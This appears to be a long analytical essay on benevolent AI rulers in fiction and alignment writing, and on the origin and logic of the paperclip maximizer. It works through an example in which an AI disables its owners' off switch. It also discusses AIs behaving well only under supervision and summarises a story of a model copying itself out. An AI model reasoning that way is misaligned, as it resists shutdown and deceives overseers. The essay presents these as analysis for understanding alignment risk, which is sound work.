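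The Sysop avoids the mistake Williamson depicted, since it protects people from each other but leaves them free to hurt themselves. Someone still has to define harm and consent, including when parents make choices for children who cannot consent. A person with enough computing power might also create conscious beings in a simulation and mistreat them, and the Sysop would need to determine whether those beings are property or people it must protect. Citizens of the Culture are protected mainly by their ability to leave, but dissenters could not leave the Sysop, because it runs underneath every place they could move to.

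Orion's Arm has a local version of the same thing, the "angelnet", a network of tiny machines that protects everybody in an area. Both groups could have taken the idea from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) rather than from each other. The book was well known in both circles and had already proposed "active shields", automatic defences against dangerous nanotechnology.

By 2004 Yudkowsky had come to think that programmers should not choose humanity's values. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he proposed that the first superintelligence should act on an estimate of what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. He used the example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Someone who wants the diamond and wrongly believes it is in box A will ask for box A, but in a sense wants box B.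 Yudkowsky called this deeper want a volition.

Yudkowsky's proposed AI would extrapolate the wishes of all of humanity and act where they agreed. He wanted it to be easier for a minority to block an action than for a majority to start one. He also meant the arrangement to be temporary, an "initial dynamic" or first set of rules that might select its own replacement.

Yudkowsky's proposal is a serious attempt to explain how a machine could come to have good values, a problem Banks had skipped. But it raises a problem of legitimacy. Voters who lose an election can check the count, whereas a person who objects to the AI's decision would be told that a wiser version of themselves approves of it, and could not check whether this was true. Yudkowsky saw the danger and considered a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could veto it but not change it. This would give one person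 a veto over the future of the species, and that person would have to recognise a bad outcome that a superintelligence had judged good. The wishes of very different people also might never converge, however long they thought.

By his own account, Yudkowsky mostly learned from Banks what to avoid. In the blog post *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he objected that everything important in the Culture depends on the Minds, which pushes humans out of the centre of their own history and leaves those who want to matter with little to do. He preferred a superintelligence that was not a person and stayed in the background like a law of nature. The post shows that he knew the novels and defined his aims partly against them, but he wrote it four years after *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, so it is poor evidence that Banks shaped the earlier plan.

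Bostrom defines a singleton as a single decision-making agency at the highest level of world order, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligence would all qualify, and Bostrom stressed that a singleton could be good or bad. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) argues that if many powers compete without limit, the winners may be whichever beings work hardest and reproduce fastest, even if they have given up everything that makes life worth living. A singleton could stop that competition. The concept has little to do with any particular story, and it addresses how rule by one agency would come about and what it would be for, which fiction about benevolent rulers often leaves out.

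The Palladium opinion essay *God Hates Singletons* treats Yudkowsky's Friendly AI as a planned singleton, an AI that would first stop anyone else from building a dangerous one and then deliver a utopia. According to the essay, researchers later replaced "friendly" with "aligned", partly to distance the idea from science-fiction utopianism. The essay also sees the same belief in a 2019 remark by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, about the company's chance to "capture the light cone of all future value". The light cone is the region a signal sent now could ever reach.

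Palladium argues that no singleton could last. It divides the engineering task into benevolence, which means giving the AI good values, and stability, which means ensuring that it keeps them and continues to act as one agent. Changing the world makes a ruler's old concepts obsolete, as has happened to the eighteenth-century idea of liberty. A large mind also needs specialised parts, which compete for resources as armies, agencies and cities do. With no outside enemy to unite them, the parts would eventually fight. The essay supports its argument with results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself.

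The mathematical argument is weaker than the political one. Governments don't prove their own consistency, yet some constitutions have lasted for two centuries, and a singleton would only have to hold together long enough to do something irreversible. The political argument should worry supporters of a benevolent singleton more than opponents. If a ruler's values drift, its subjects may find out only after they have given up the means to replace it.

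In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012), the artificial general intelligence researcher Ben Goertzel describes an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would cure disease, end scarcity of basic goods and prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its mission. Goertzel would give it strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would have to consider suggestions from thoughtful humans that it had misinterpreted its instructions. Within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

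Goertzel based his argument on the risks of rapid technological change, not on a novel, but the Nanny is recognisably what Sledge should have built. It has a rule against overriding its wards and a duty to hear complaints. However, it keeps Sledge's lock in the form of an inhibition against changing its goals. The safeguards also depend on the Nanny's own judgement, since it decides what a majority would oppose and whether a complaint is thoughtful. The handover is odd too, because the Nanny is meant to hold back superintelligence until people understand it better, yet it must give the world to one on the appointed date whether they understand it or not.

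The physicist Max Tegmark compared several possible rulers in *Life 3.0* (2017) without recommending any of them. The book opens with his own fictional story about a secretive company that uses its AI, Prometheus, to take over the world through online work, media and politics. A later chapter describes a dozen possible futures, including four in which a superintelligence holds power over people living alongside it.

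| Future | What the AI does | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | Runs society openly, with strict rules and heavy surveillance | Move between regions that offer different ways of life |
| Protector god | Intervenes secretly, so that people still feel in control | Very little, since many doubt that it exists |
| Gatekeeper | Interferes only to stop anyone building another superintelligence | Manage everything else themselves |
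| Zookeeper | Keeps some humans alive for its own reasons | Complain |

Tegmark asks whether humans in each future exist, are safe, are happy and are in control. The separate questions are useful because stories about kind machines tend to treat them as one. Under the benevolent dictator, people are safe and many are happy, but they are not in control, and they can move between regions but cannot leave the system. Under the gatekeeper, they run nearly all their own affairs, including those that go badly. Tegmark says less about how a society that had chosen badly would move from one of these futures to another, which would be impossible in most of them.

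### Company leaders on the Culture

Banks's readers now include people who run AI companies. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called the Culture series "brilliant" and "formative" and described it as the best picture of a future with artificial general intelligence. The literary scholars Geoff Boucher and Emily McAvan collected these remarks for *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (2026). In these remarks, Hassabis praises the world Banks described but does not discuss letting Minds govern.

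Hassabis's recent comments about the future resemble the economy of Banks's Culture more than its government. In 2025 he predicted an era of "radical abundance". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he expected cheap energy from fusion or better solar power to make desalination affordable and so ease water shortages. He did not think this would cure every human failing, and he called fair sharing "the next big question". In a conversation published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) in June 2026, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and asked for regulation "fleet-footed" enough to keep up with them, whereas the Culture has no companies to regulate.

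Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote about Banks at more length in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay named after a Richard Brautigan poem in which machines watch over people who have gone back to nature. Early on, he complains that discussions of radical AI futures have an excessively "sci-fi" tone, which brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable. But near the end he discusses Banks's *The Player of Games*. In the novel, a man from the Culture travels to a brutal empire that chooses its leaders through an elaborate game, and he beats the emperor. Amodei takes this to show that the Culture's values are a winning strategy even in a contest designed by people who despise them.

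Boucher and McAvan paraphrase this passage loosely, saying that the Culture's values win because it uses AI to bypass competition and violence. Amodei actually says that the values add up from "a million small decisions that have clear moral force". For example, most people agree that children should not die of preventable disease, and it is easy to argue from there that every child has the same claim to protection. He argues that such intuitions eventually lead to the rule of law and democracy, and that AI could speed up this process, which would not require AI to rule.

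Amodei's summary leaves out that Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, manipulates the player into making the trip because the Minds want the empire to fall. Facing defeat, the emperor tries to kill the player and dies when a Culture drone deflects the shot. The player learns only afterwards how thoroughly his own side has used him. The novel therefore offers a second explanation for the Culture's victory besides its values, which is that it has superintelligent planners and is willing to deceive people, including its own citizens.

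Elon Musk, who runs xAI, SpaceX and Tesla, has mentioned Iain Banks's Culture novels most often. In a June 2018 post, quoted in Tobias Carroll's *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*, he called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". He has also named several SpaceX craft after Culture ships. At the US-Saudi Investment Forum in November 2025, he recommended the novels as a picture of "what a probable positive AI future is like", according to Briefly's *Elon Musk says AI and robotics will make money 'irrelevant'*. By calling that future "probable", Musk treats the Culture as a forecast, which goes further than anything Hassabis or Amodei wrote.

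Musk's forecast is chiefly about money. In June 2026, shortly before SpaceX's stock-market debut made him the world's first trillionaire, he predicted that robots would produce goods and services faster than the money supply grew, until money stopped mattering. *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports this argument and Musk's reliance on Banks. The following month, Fortune (2026) covered an interview with The Economist in which Musk predicted this would happen within a decade.

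Musk's prediction that money will become irrelevant does not quite work as economics. If goods multiply while the supply of money stays fixed, prices fall and each dollar buys more. Money becomes irrelevant only if nobody has to choose between uses of anything scarce, and Musk himself told the Saudi forum that electricity and mass would remain limited. Salon (2025) made a similar objection, asking how people would get the things that machines cannot make. In the Culture, the Minds solve this problem by planning the economy, and nobody owns them. Musk instead proposes a "universal high income", which some institution would have to pay for and administer. He replied "Yeah, pretty much" when the interviewer pointed out that he was becoming a multi-trillionaire just as money was about to lose its value.

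Musk also does not expect humans to be in charge. In the Economist interview, he said they were unlikely to still be in control in ten years, and found the idea of their ruling AI as hard to imagine as chimpanzees ruling people. In remarks transcribed in *In a new interview, Elon Musk clearly says he expects AIs can't stay under control*, he said that if humans have 1% of all intelligence, it is difficult to imagine that they will direct the rest. He wanted to make sure that "humans are along for the ride". Authority does not always go to the most intelligent, since shareholders routinely dismiss executives who know far more about the business than they do. But shareholders have courts and police behind them, so the comparison helps only if people keep some means of enforcement that the AI cannot take over.

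Musk has used an analogy to explain why the machines would be kind. The cortex, the thinking part of the brain, spends much of its effort trying to please the limbic system, which supplies instincts and feelings. He suggested that AI might try to please the cortex in the same way, and that people would give it a purpose. Quartz reported that he considered this future the most likely one and connected it with the Culture. However, the cortex and limbic system share a body and die together, while an AI that neglected people would not obviously suffer for it. The analogy therefore works only if AI and people already share an interest, which is what it is supposed to explain.

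### Rule without politics

Boucher and McAvan think the Culture novels appeal to AI executives because the books make a "post-political order" seem normal. Superintelligent systems govern this apparent anarchist utopia on everybody's behalf, and nobody has to argue about power. Boucher and McAvan think the novels give executives a ready-made vision to justify what they are already doing, but do not cause them to build AI. The promise of distant abundance then makes lost jobs and concentrated power in the near future seem acceptable.

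Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, is central to their case. The Culture values openness and abhors violence, but Special Circumstances deceives people and its agents topple governments. The scholars compare this to the "state of exception" described by the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when the ordinary rules no longer apply. An executive who misses the novels' irony might conclude that a sufficiently clever elite may break the rules for everyone's good. Banks included critics of the Culture, such as Horza in *Consider Phlebas*, who tells a Culture agent, "You're ruled by your machines", but Banks himself clearly preferred the Culture.

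The paper is better on the novels than on the executives. Its evidence about the executives consists largely of public praise, reading lists and the names of companies and spacecraft, and it does not identify a decision that anyone would have made differently without Banks. It is also sometimes unfair to the Culture. It quotes Banks as saying that humans and human-level drones "have a status somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". In Banks's essay, this sentence is about starships, which do not need a crew, and he also gives those humans and drones a vote on every issue that affects them.

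An admirer of Banks could reply that nobody is proposing to adopt the Culture's constitution. People can want a society without poverty or drudgery, where everyone is free to live as they like, and still leave politics to decide how to get there. Hassabis fits this defence well because his public proposals are regulation and fair distribution by human institutions. He has not explained how the distribution would work, but he treats it as an unsolved problem.

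In domestic government, Amodei suggests that AI could help courts be more impartial, help citizens find common ground, and tell people which public benefits they are entitled to. He says he does not want to "literally replace judges with AI systems". He also thinks a mature science of AI would let people inspect an AI adviser for hidden bias in ways they cannot inspect a judge.

Amodei's plan for foreign policy has more in common with *The Player of Games*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for advanced AI and deny chips to its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported its strategy. Eventually, the remaining opponents would be better off giving up the competition. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have won. People outside the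 coalition would have no vote on this. The plan still differs greatly from Special Circumstances, because voters in the member countries could remove the governments that ran it. That safeguard is only as strong as their elections. Amodei's sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026 (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026), calls it "deeply unclear" whether existing political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring.

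One of his economic suggestions comes closer to rule by Minds. Amodei writes that once people can no longer earn a living by working, AI systems might run a capitalist economy and distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, based on values that ultimately come from humans. He offers this as one possibility among several, with "tons of possible problems". It would still let machines decide who gets what, which is much of what governments argue about. This raises the same problem as coherent extrapolated volition, because a person who receives too little would need someone other than the AI to appeal to.

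That defence fails for Musk, who presents the Culture as a likely future, expects AI to be in charge of it, and in these interviews describes no way for people to correct or replace the machines. His universal high income also depends on the consent of whoever owns the machines, a problem Banks avoided by leaving owners out of the Culture. The economist Ioana Marinescu, whom Rogelberg quotes, fears that the people who profit from AI will later ask, "Why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?"

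A society could also acquire something like an AI ruler without appointing one. Sandberg, whom Orion's Arm credits with part of its history of the archailects' rise, has since co-written *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, on AI built into institutions. Amodei's courts illustrate the difficulty. Suppose that an AI drafts a recommendation in every case and judges may overrule it. At first they often do. After some years the recommendations have a better record than the judges, lawyers write their arguments for the AI, and a judge who departs from its advice has to explain why. The statute still lets judges overrule the AI, but doing so would require judges who had stayed in practice at deciding cases unaided and an appeal court that did not consult the same system.

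## The paperclip maximizer

The paperclip maximizer is probably the best-known thought experiment in AI alignment. Williamson's humanoids and Goertzel's Nanny exist to look after people, even if they do it badly, but the maximizer treats people only as obstacles or raw material. Unlike the archailects, it started in an argument about real AI, and fiction writers took it up later.

### Grey goo and hegemonising swarms

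Stories about something that consumes everything are older than the paperclip maximizer. In Greg Bear's novel *Blood Music* (1985), a biologist engineers intelligent cells that escape and absorb most of the living things in North America. A year later, in *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that microscopic self-copying machines might outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He called this the "gray goo" problem, which became the usual name for this kind of disaster. The machines need not be gray or gooey. The name was meant to suggest that something capable of wiping out life might be less interesting than crabgrass, and that winning a contest for survival does not make something valuable.

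Banks's Culture novel *Excession* (1996) includes a larger version, "hegemonising swarms" of self-replicating machines that try to turn everything they reach into more of themselves. The galaxy's established civilisations usually stop them.

Goo spreads because all it does is copy itself, so engineers could contain it through its design. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, suggested making such machines depend on a rare chemical, or designing them so that almost any mutation would disable them. A machine that could plan would get around the first safeguard by seeking out the chemical. Bostrom described the danger of such machines separately, under "badly programmed superintelligence". In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. He described the error as turning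 a subgoal into a supergoal.

The first version of that paper dates from 2001, so the main parts of the later thought experiment, except the paperclips, were already in print: a harmless-looking goal, a very capable machine, and people who die because the machine can use their matter.

### Who mentioned paperclips first

The earliest known mention is in a post that Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003, during an argument about hostile AIs. He wrote that he would be less disturbed if he expected them to have any of the qualities under discussion "except for pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not explain the example or present it as new.

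*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) gave the first full description of the paperclip maximizer. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that has a single "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as it can, and resists any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, the superintelligence converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003. An archived copy of his homepage from 29 July does not list the paper, but one from 5 August does.

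Yudkowsky's post is therefore more than four months older than the conference. But authors submit conference papers months in advance, and Bostrom may have written his before March, so it is unclear who thought of the example first. The casual tone of Yudkowsky's post also suggests that he was repeating an example, either his own or someone else's. The two men knew each other's work. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky twice on other points but credits nobody for the paperclips.

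In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast transcript, Yudkowsky said of the example's inventor, "As far as I know, it's me", but added that it could still be Bostrom. Someone had searched the archives for him and found that he was the first to say "paperclips" on the list where he thought the idea began. In 2023 he offered $200 for an older message in which he remembered describing tiny molecules shaped like paperclips, but nobody seems to have found it.

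A more recent search of the Extropians and SL4 archives, using the AI model Claude, also found nothing before March 2003, but it was not exhaustive. It dated the first paperclip discussion on SL4 to June 2004, although Yudkowsky had written there about a "paperclip optimization process" on 15 February. The search may have missed other messages too, and it could not cover conversations that were never written down.

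*Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on LessWrong's old wiki, credited Bostrom. Later versions of the entry credited conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky "circa 2003", and then Yudkowsky on the Extropians list. Based on the surviving evidence, Yudkowsky has the better claim to the word and Bostrom to the worked-out scenario. They may have chosen paperclips independently, but that would be quite a coincidence, since they were in close contact and used the example within a few months of each other.

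### How the argument works

Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines the machine as an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. More exactly, it adds up how long each paperclip lasts, so one that exists for two years counts twice as much as one that exists for a year. This goal gives no weight to people or anything else.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The thesis answers many people's first reaction to the paperclip maximizer, which is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be too clever to want paperclips. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis leaves open whether a fully rational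 or wise being could want paperclips. He also allows minor exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind might not be able to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

Yudkowsky supports the thesis with a thought experiment in which a visitor from another dimension offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would work out how to make a great many, and they would still grow food and do research, because starving or ignorant people make fewer paperclips. He argues that if a civilisation can plan well for paperclips as a means to something else, a machine whose final goal is paperclips could plan equally well. He had earlier held a different view, and in a 2004 message to SL4 he looked back on having been "so mistaken" about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

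The thesis is only that such a mind is possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, from an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to create, also stresses that the thesis describes what could exist and implies nothing in favour of paperclips.

Bostrom's second idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, explains why a silly goal would be dangerous. Staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, and acquiring resources are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom credits the underlying idea to two 2008 papers by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. He disliked Omohundro's term "drives", pointing out that most people have good reasons to fill in their tax returns but no drive to do it.

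A small example shows how these aims follow from arithmetic. Suppose an AI controls one machine, which makes a million paperclips a year. There is an even chance its owners will switch it off after the first year. Otherwise it will run for ten years in total. The AI can build two more machines or disable the off switch, but each takes a year, during which it makes no paperclips. Its goal does not depend on how long the paperclips last.

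| Plan | Calculation (millions) | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips from the start | 1 + (½ × 9) | 5.5 million |
| Build machines, then make paperclips | ½ × 9 × 3 | 13.5 million |
| Disable the switch, then make paperclips | 9 × 1 | 9 million |
| Disable the switch, build machines, then make paperclips | 8 × 3 | 24 million |

The AI chooses the last plan. Its goal includes nothing about machines or survival, and it would rank the plans the same way if it were making staples or vaccines.

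Some parts of this result depend on the numbers more than others. Building machines beats making paperclips straight away unless the chance of a shutdown is above about 94%. Disabling the switch is a closer decision. The AI would do better to leave the switch alone and save the year if the chance of a shutdown were below 11%, or if the owners could catch more than about 44% of attempts to tamper with the switch and shut the AI down immediately. An AI of this kind cooperates when cooperation yields more paperclips, so its good behaviour under close supervision is poor evidence of how it would behave without supervision.

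The same calculation applies to people as to the switch, so the machine does not need to hate people to kill them. In a list of theses that Econlib (2016) reprinted with replies by the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky describes leaving a person alive as an "opportunity cost", because the machine could have used that person's atoms for paperclips.

An AI that reasons like this would also protect its goal, because a future version of itself that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips. In 2003 Bostrom found this argument reassuring. He compared a superintelligence with a friendly top goal to a true friend, who would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you, and he saw this as a good reason to give AIs clear, explicit goals. He concluded that the safest course was probably to develop superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care. But the argument applies equally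 to a bad goal. If programmers made a small mistake in the goal, the AI would have a reason to stop them from fixing it, as happens to Sledge with the machines he built in "With Folded Hands".

### What went wrong with the machine?

Bostrom's paper attributes the AI's paperclip goal to a well-meaning team of programmers making "a big mistake in designing its goal system". In today's terms, this is outer misalignment, the same kind of flaw as in the humanoids' Prime Directive. Popular versions usually add a factory owner who tells the AI to make as many paperclips as possible, an instruction it follows literally.

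In the 2018 transcript, Yudkowsky called the factory story a distortion that had crept in as people passed the idea on. He argued that the first artificial general intelligence will come from a research laboratory, where people will not be "dumb enough" to tell it to make paperclips. He compared that mistake to a Hollywood plot, in which somebody has to be stupid for the story to start. He worried instead that nobody knows how to make an AI adopt a chosen goal and keep it, so the AI would end up with an effectively random one. The best way to satisfy that goal might happen to be making tiny molecular shapes that resemble paperclips.

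This is inner misalignment, in which training leaves an AI with a goal other than the one it was trained towards. The essay *the flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* distinguishes it from outer misalignment using a man called John who gives orders to an AI called Mary. If John asks for the wrong thing and Mary supplies it, the failure is outer. If he asks for ten paperclips and Mary ignores him and makes mountains of them because her training happened to leave her fond of paperclips, the failure is inner. John can prevent the outer failure by thinking harder about his request, but no wording will prevent the inner one.

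The early texts do not clearly support Yudkowsky's account of what he meant. In his March 2003 post he does not explain how the AI acquired its goal. In the February 2004 message he wrote that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course". He was joking, but he described the goal as something the builder chooses. The terms "inner" and "outer" alignment became common only after 2019, when researchers had begun to worry about goals that emerge from training. In 2003 it was natural to imagine programmers writing an AI's goals by hand. Yudkowsky may well remember his intention correctly, and the message he was looking for in 2023 might prove it, but the example as others received it in 2003 fits Bostrom's reading at least as well.

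By 2022 the dispute was confusing people who thought they understood the field. No77e (2023), in *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, described seeing Yudkowsky reject the usual moral on Twitter as "false and not valuable". No77e pointed out that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the popular blog *Wait But Why* and Rob Miles's videos about a stamp-collecting AI had all taught that moral.

LessWrong's editors tried to fix the problem by changing the name. The entry was still titled *Paperclip Maximizer* in September 2020, but by April 2023 it had become *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, about an AI that fills the universe with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". Nobody would order a squiggle, so the new name doesn't suggest a factory owner who foolishly asked for too many. A historical note in the entry explains the two readings. The note originally presented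 it as fact that the intended lesson was inner misalignment, but an editor later changed it to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this, which is closer to the evidence.

The repair only partly worked. The entry still describes the squiggle maximizer as increasing "the number of paperclips", and Yudkowsky kept the old name in his own definition. "Squiggle" may also mislead readers into thinking that small size is part of the prediction. Yudkowsky has said that giant nickel squiggles would serve his argument equally well, as long as they were worthless even to someone with very broad sympathies. Small ones are just a natural guess, because an agent that scores a point for each object will make each one with as few resources as it can. When someone asked how many uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles, he guessed one in four, give or take one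 or two orders of magnitude.

### Paperclips return to fiction

The maximizer became a stock character on LessWrong, usually called Clippy, after the animated paperclip that offered help in Microsoft Office. Yudkowsky's post *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) used it as an opponent. In the standard puzzle, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Readers tend to sympathise with the second prisoner, which muddles the question of why anyone should cooperate. Yudkowsky replaced the prisoners with humanity, trying to save billions of lives, and an AI that wanted a few more paperclips. Around 2010, a LessWrong user named Clippy joined discussions in character as a polite AI who could not see why the other members did not value paperclips.

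The game designer Frank Lantz brought the idea to a much larger audience in October 2017 with *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game with a plain interface of text and buttons. The player is the AI and at first makes one paperclip per click. The player then automates production, sets prices, plays the stock market and wins people's trust with gifts such as a cure for cancer. Once trusted, the AI uses hypnotic drones to take control of people. Eventually its self-copying probes convert the rest of the universe into paperclips.

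Yudkowsky called the game "lovely" but included it in his complaint about the factory story. The game is a good way to learn about instrumental convergence, because players discover for themselves that making paperclips right away is a poor strategy. It departs from the theory near the end, when some of the probes abandon the goal of making paperclips and the player has to fight them. In the SL4 exchange of February 2004, Yudkowsky had argued that distant parts of a paperclip-making mind would have no reason to fight, because their goal never changes. The game needed an enemy for its last act, but the change is also a fair criticism of that argument, because a mind that copies itself across light years has its own alignment problem of keeping every copy pursuing the same goal.

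*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2022), updates the character for modern machine learning. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook leaves an experimental model, HQU, to train overnight. One of its training texts is an old web page about Clippy, an evil AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to turn on people. HQU notices that Clippy's situation matches its own and assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. If Clippy won, it could set its own reward as high as it liked, so even this tiny probability is enough to shift HQU's choices towards what Clippy would do. HQU then takes those choices as further evidence that it is Clippy. It hacks a website, copies itself out, exploits a flaw in a cryptocurrency and is soon spending $50 million an hour on computing.

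HQU seeks reward rather than paperclips, but it takes the villain's role from a story about paperclips, so the thought experiment helps cause the disaster. Gwern also has HQU consider and reject the idea that it is "Celest-A.I.", a reference to the ruler in *Friendship is Optimal*. By then, a writer could expect readers to know many fictional AIs.

Orion's Arm took up the idea later. In November 2017, members were recommending *Universal Paperclips* to each other, and one explained the thought experiment in its factory form. Worldtree (2023) made it part of the setting's history in *The Mortsobkin Paperclip Maximizer Blight*, first published on 6 September 2023. In the year 6577 of the setting's calendar, users of a forum for hacking public fabrication machines start a joke based on "an ancient parable" about a wire tool for holding together paper made from trees. The joke spreads, and the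 hacked software persuades millions of citizens to donate property, resources and computing time. The resulting swarm consumes decommissioned habitats across much of the region, turning them into paperclips with nearly 98% efficiency, until the governors shut it down as it approaches the first superhuman level. The only casualty is a documentary maker, who is back in a new body within days. People trade the paperclips as keepsakes for eight centuries.

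It is unusually clear here that collaborative fiction took the idea from research vocabulary. The entry appeared twenty years after the texts of 2003, has the thought experiment's name in its title, and refers to it inside the story as an old parable. The writers changed how the idea worked. The Mortsobkin swarm gets its materials because people find it funny and give them away. Bostrom's version lacks this route, which might be useful to include in a real threat model. The swarm stops when the governors turn it off, so the entry leaves out resistance to shutdown, the part of the argument that worried researchers most.

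### Objections and replies

An Orion's Arm member objected in the 2017 discussion that an AI able to learn how to make paperclips so well could surely learn new goals. Keith Henson had said something similar on SL4 in 2004. He suggested that the machine might think about what paperclips are for, switch to report covers because they do the job better, and then rethink how paper is fastened altogether. Yudkowsky asked in reply why any of that would matter to a mind whose only goal was paperclips. Henson's machine makes paperclips in order to keep papers together, while the maximizer has no further goal. It would revise its subgoals constantly but judge every revision by the number of paperclips.

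Bostrom listed several exceptions to this reply. For example, if others could inspect an agent's final goals, the agent might change them to make its promises believable. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops this point, arguing that competing AIs might converge on goals that help them bargain, threaten and resist blackmail. This would matter in a world of many roughly equal AIs, but an AI would have no reason to become trustworthy to people who have nothing it needs.

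A deeper objection comes from moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. According to this objection, a mind capable of conquering the world would have to master mathematics and logic, so it would probably discover moral facts too and act on them. Bostrom replies that the thesis could hold even if such facts exist and motivate every fully rational being, because an AI could be a superb planner and still lack whatever faculty responds to them. Yudkowsky is blunter, saying that a mind could have complete knowledge of what is good "and still make paperclips". These replies show that the maximizer is possible but not that it is likely, and a critic can fairly complain that such a vivid example makes the two easy to confuse.

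Deutsch's doubts, as Harris reported them, are about likelihood. He expects AIs to be something like our descendants, with values that grow out of ours, and thinks people would have to be extremely stupid to build one that destroyed them. Yudkowsky answered that how an AI behaves when someone switches it on is an empirical question that no definition of intelligence can settle. Yudkowsky is right, but whether AIs trained on human writing resemble a maximizer with a fixed goal is also an empirical question.

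The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's simpler solution was to unplug the machine or shoot it. Yudkowsky suggested that Tyson imagine himself in the machine's place, cleverer than the person holding the gun. Instead of making threats, he would be helpful until the gun no longer mattered. The arithmetic above partly supports both men, because the off switch works as long as the owners are good at detecting tampering, and an AI that expected them to be good at it would wait.

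Another suggestion is to give the machine a limited goal. If the AI in the example wanted only a million paperclips, it could make them in the first year and would not need extra machines. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a careful reasoner would never be completely certain that it had made a million, so it might keep using resources to recount them. This argument assumes that the AI cares about vanishingly small improvements in its odds of having succeeded. A designer could tell it to stop at 99% confidence, but would still have to get the AI to adopt that goal.

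Critics also object that no real mind would have just one goal. Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would do the same damage, and that a single goal is easier to explain. This is correct if human welfare is not among the hundred. If it is, the outcome depends on how the AI trades its goals off. Suppose it adds up points for paperclips and for happy people, and each additional unit is worth as much as the last. It will then put all its resources into whichever earns more points per unit of resources, and people may get nothing. If each additional paperclip is worth a little less than the one before, the AI will at some point earn more by using resources for people instead. Even a small share might be enough. Bostrom remarked in 2003 that a tiny part of what a superintelligence could provide would guarantee "a very long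 and very good life".

The remaining disagreement is about goals that are close to human ones. A comment on Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* says that people who predict paperclips do not usually expect so simple a goal. They expect one slightly different from what humans want, and they think a powerful enough AI pursuing it would produce a world just as worthless. The thought experiment cannot establish this, because it starts with a goal that contains no human value. LessWrong's entry describes a better test case, an AI that values smiles as a sign of happiness and fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Its goal looks close to a human one, but its share of the universe would make no difference to whether anyone was happy.

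## Shared fiction written by alignment researchers

Yudkowsky has used fiction to work on an unfinished idea, unlike the Orion's Arm writers, who took a finished one from research and played with it. *Project Lawful*, also called *planecrash*, is a story of more than a million words that he wrote mainly with a co-author known as lintamande. In June 2022 he used it to set out principles for building a limited AI that would accept correction.

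### How a glowfic works

*Project Lawful* is a glowfic, a story told in forum posts called tags. Its authors take turns posting, and each plays particular characters. A commenter on *Rational actors don't respond to threats* explains that the character's picture, name and short description appear beside each post, with the author's username below them. Yudkowsky posts as "Iarwain". *Review: Planecrash* compares the story to a mix of a fantasy novel, a logic textbook and *Fifty Shades of Grey*.

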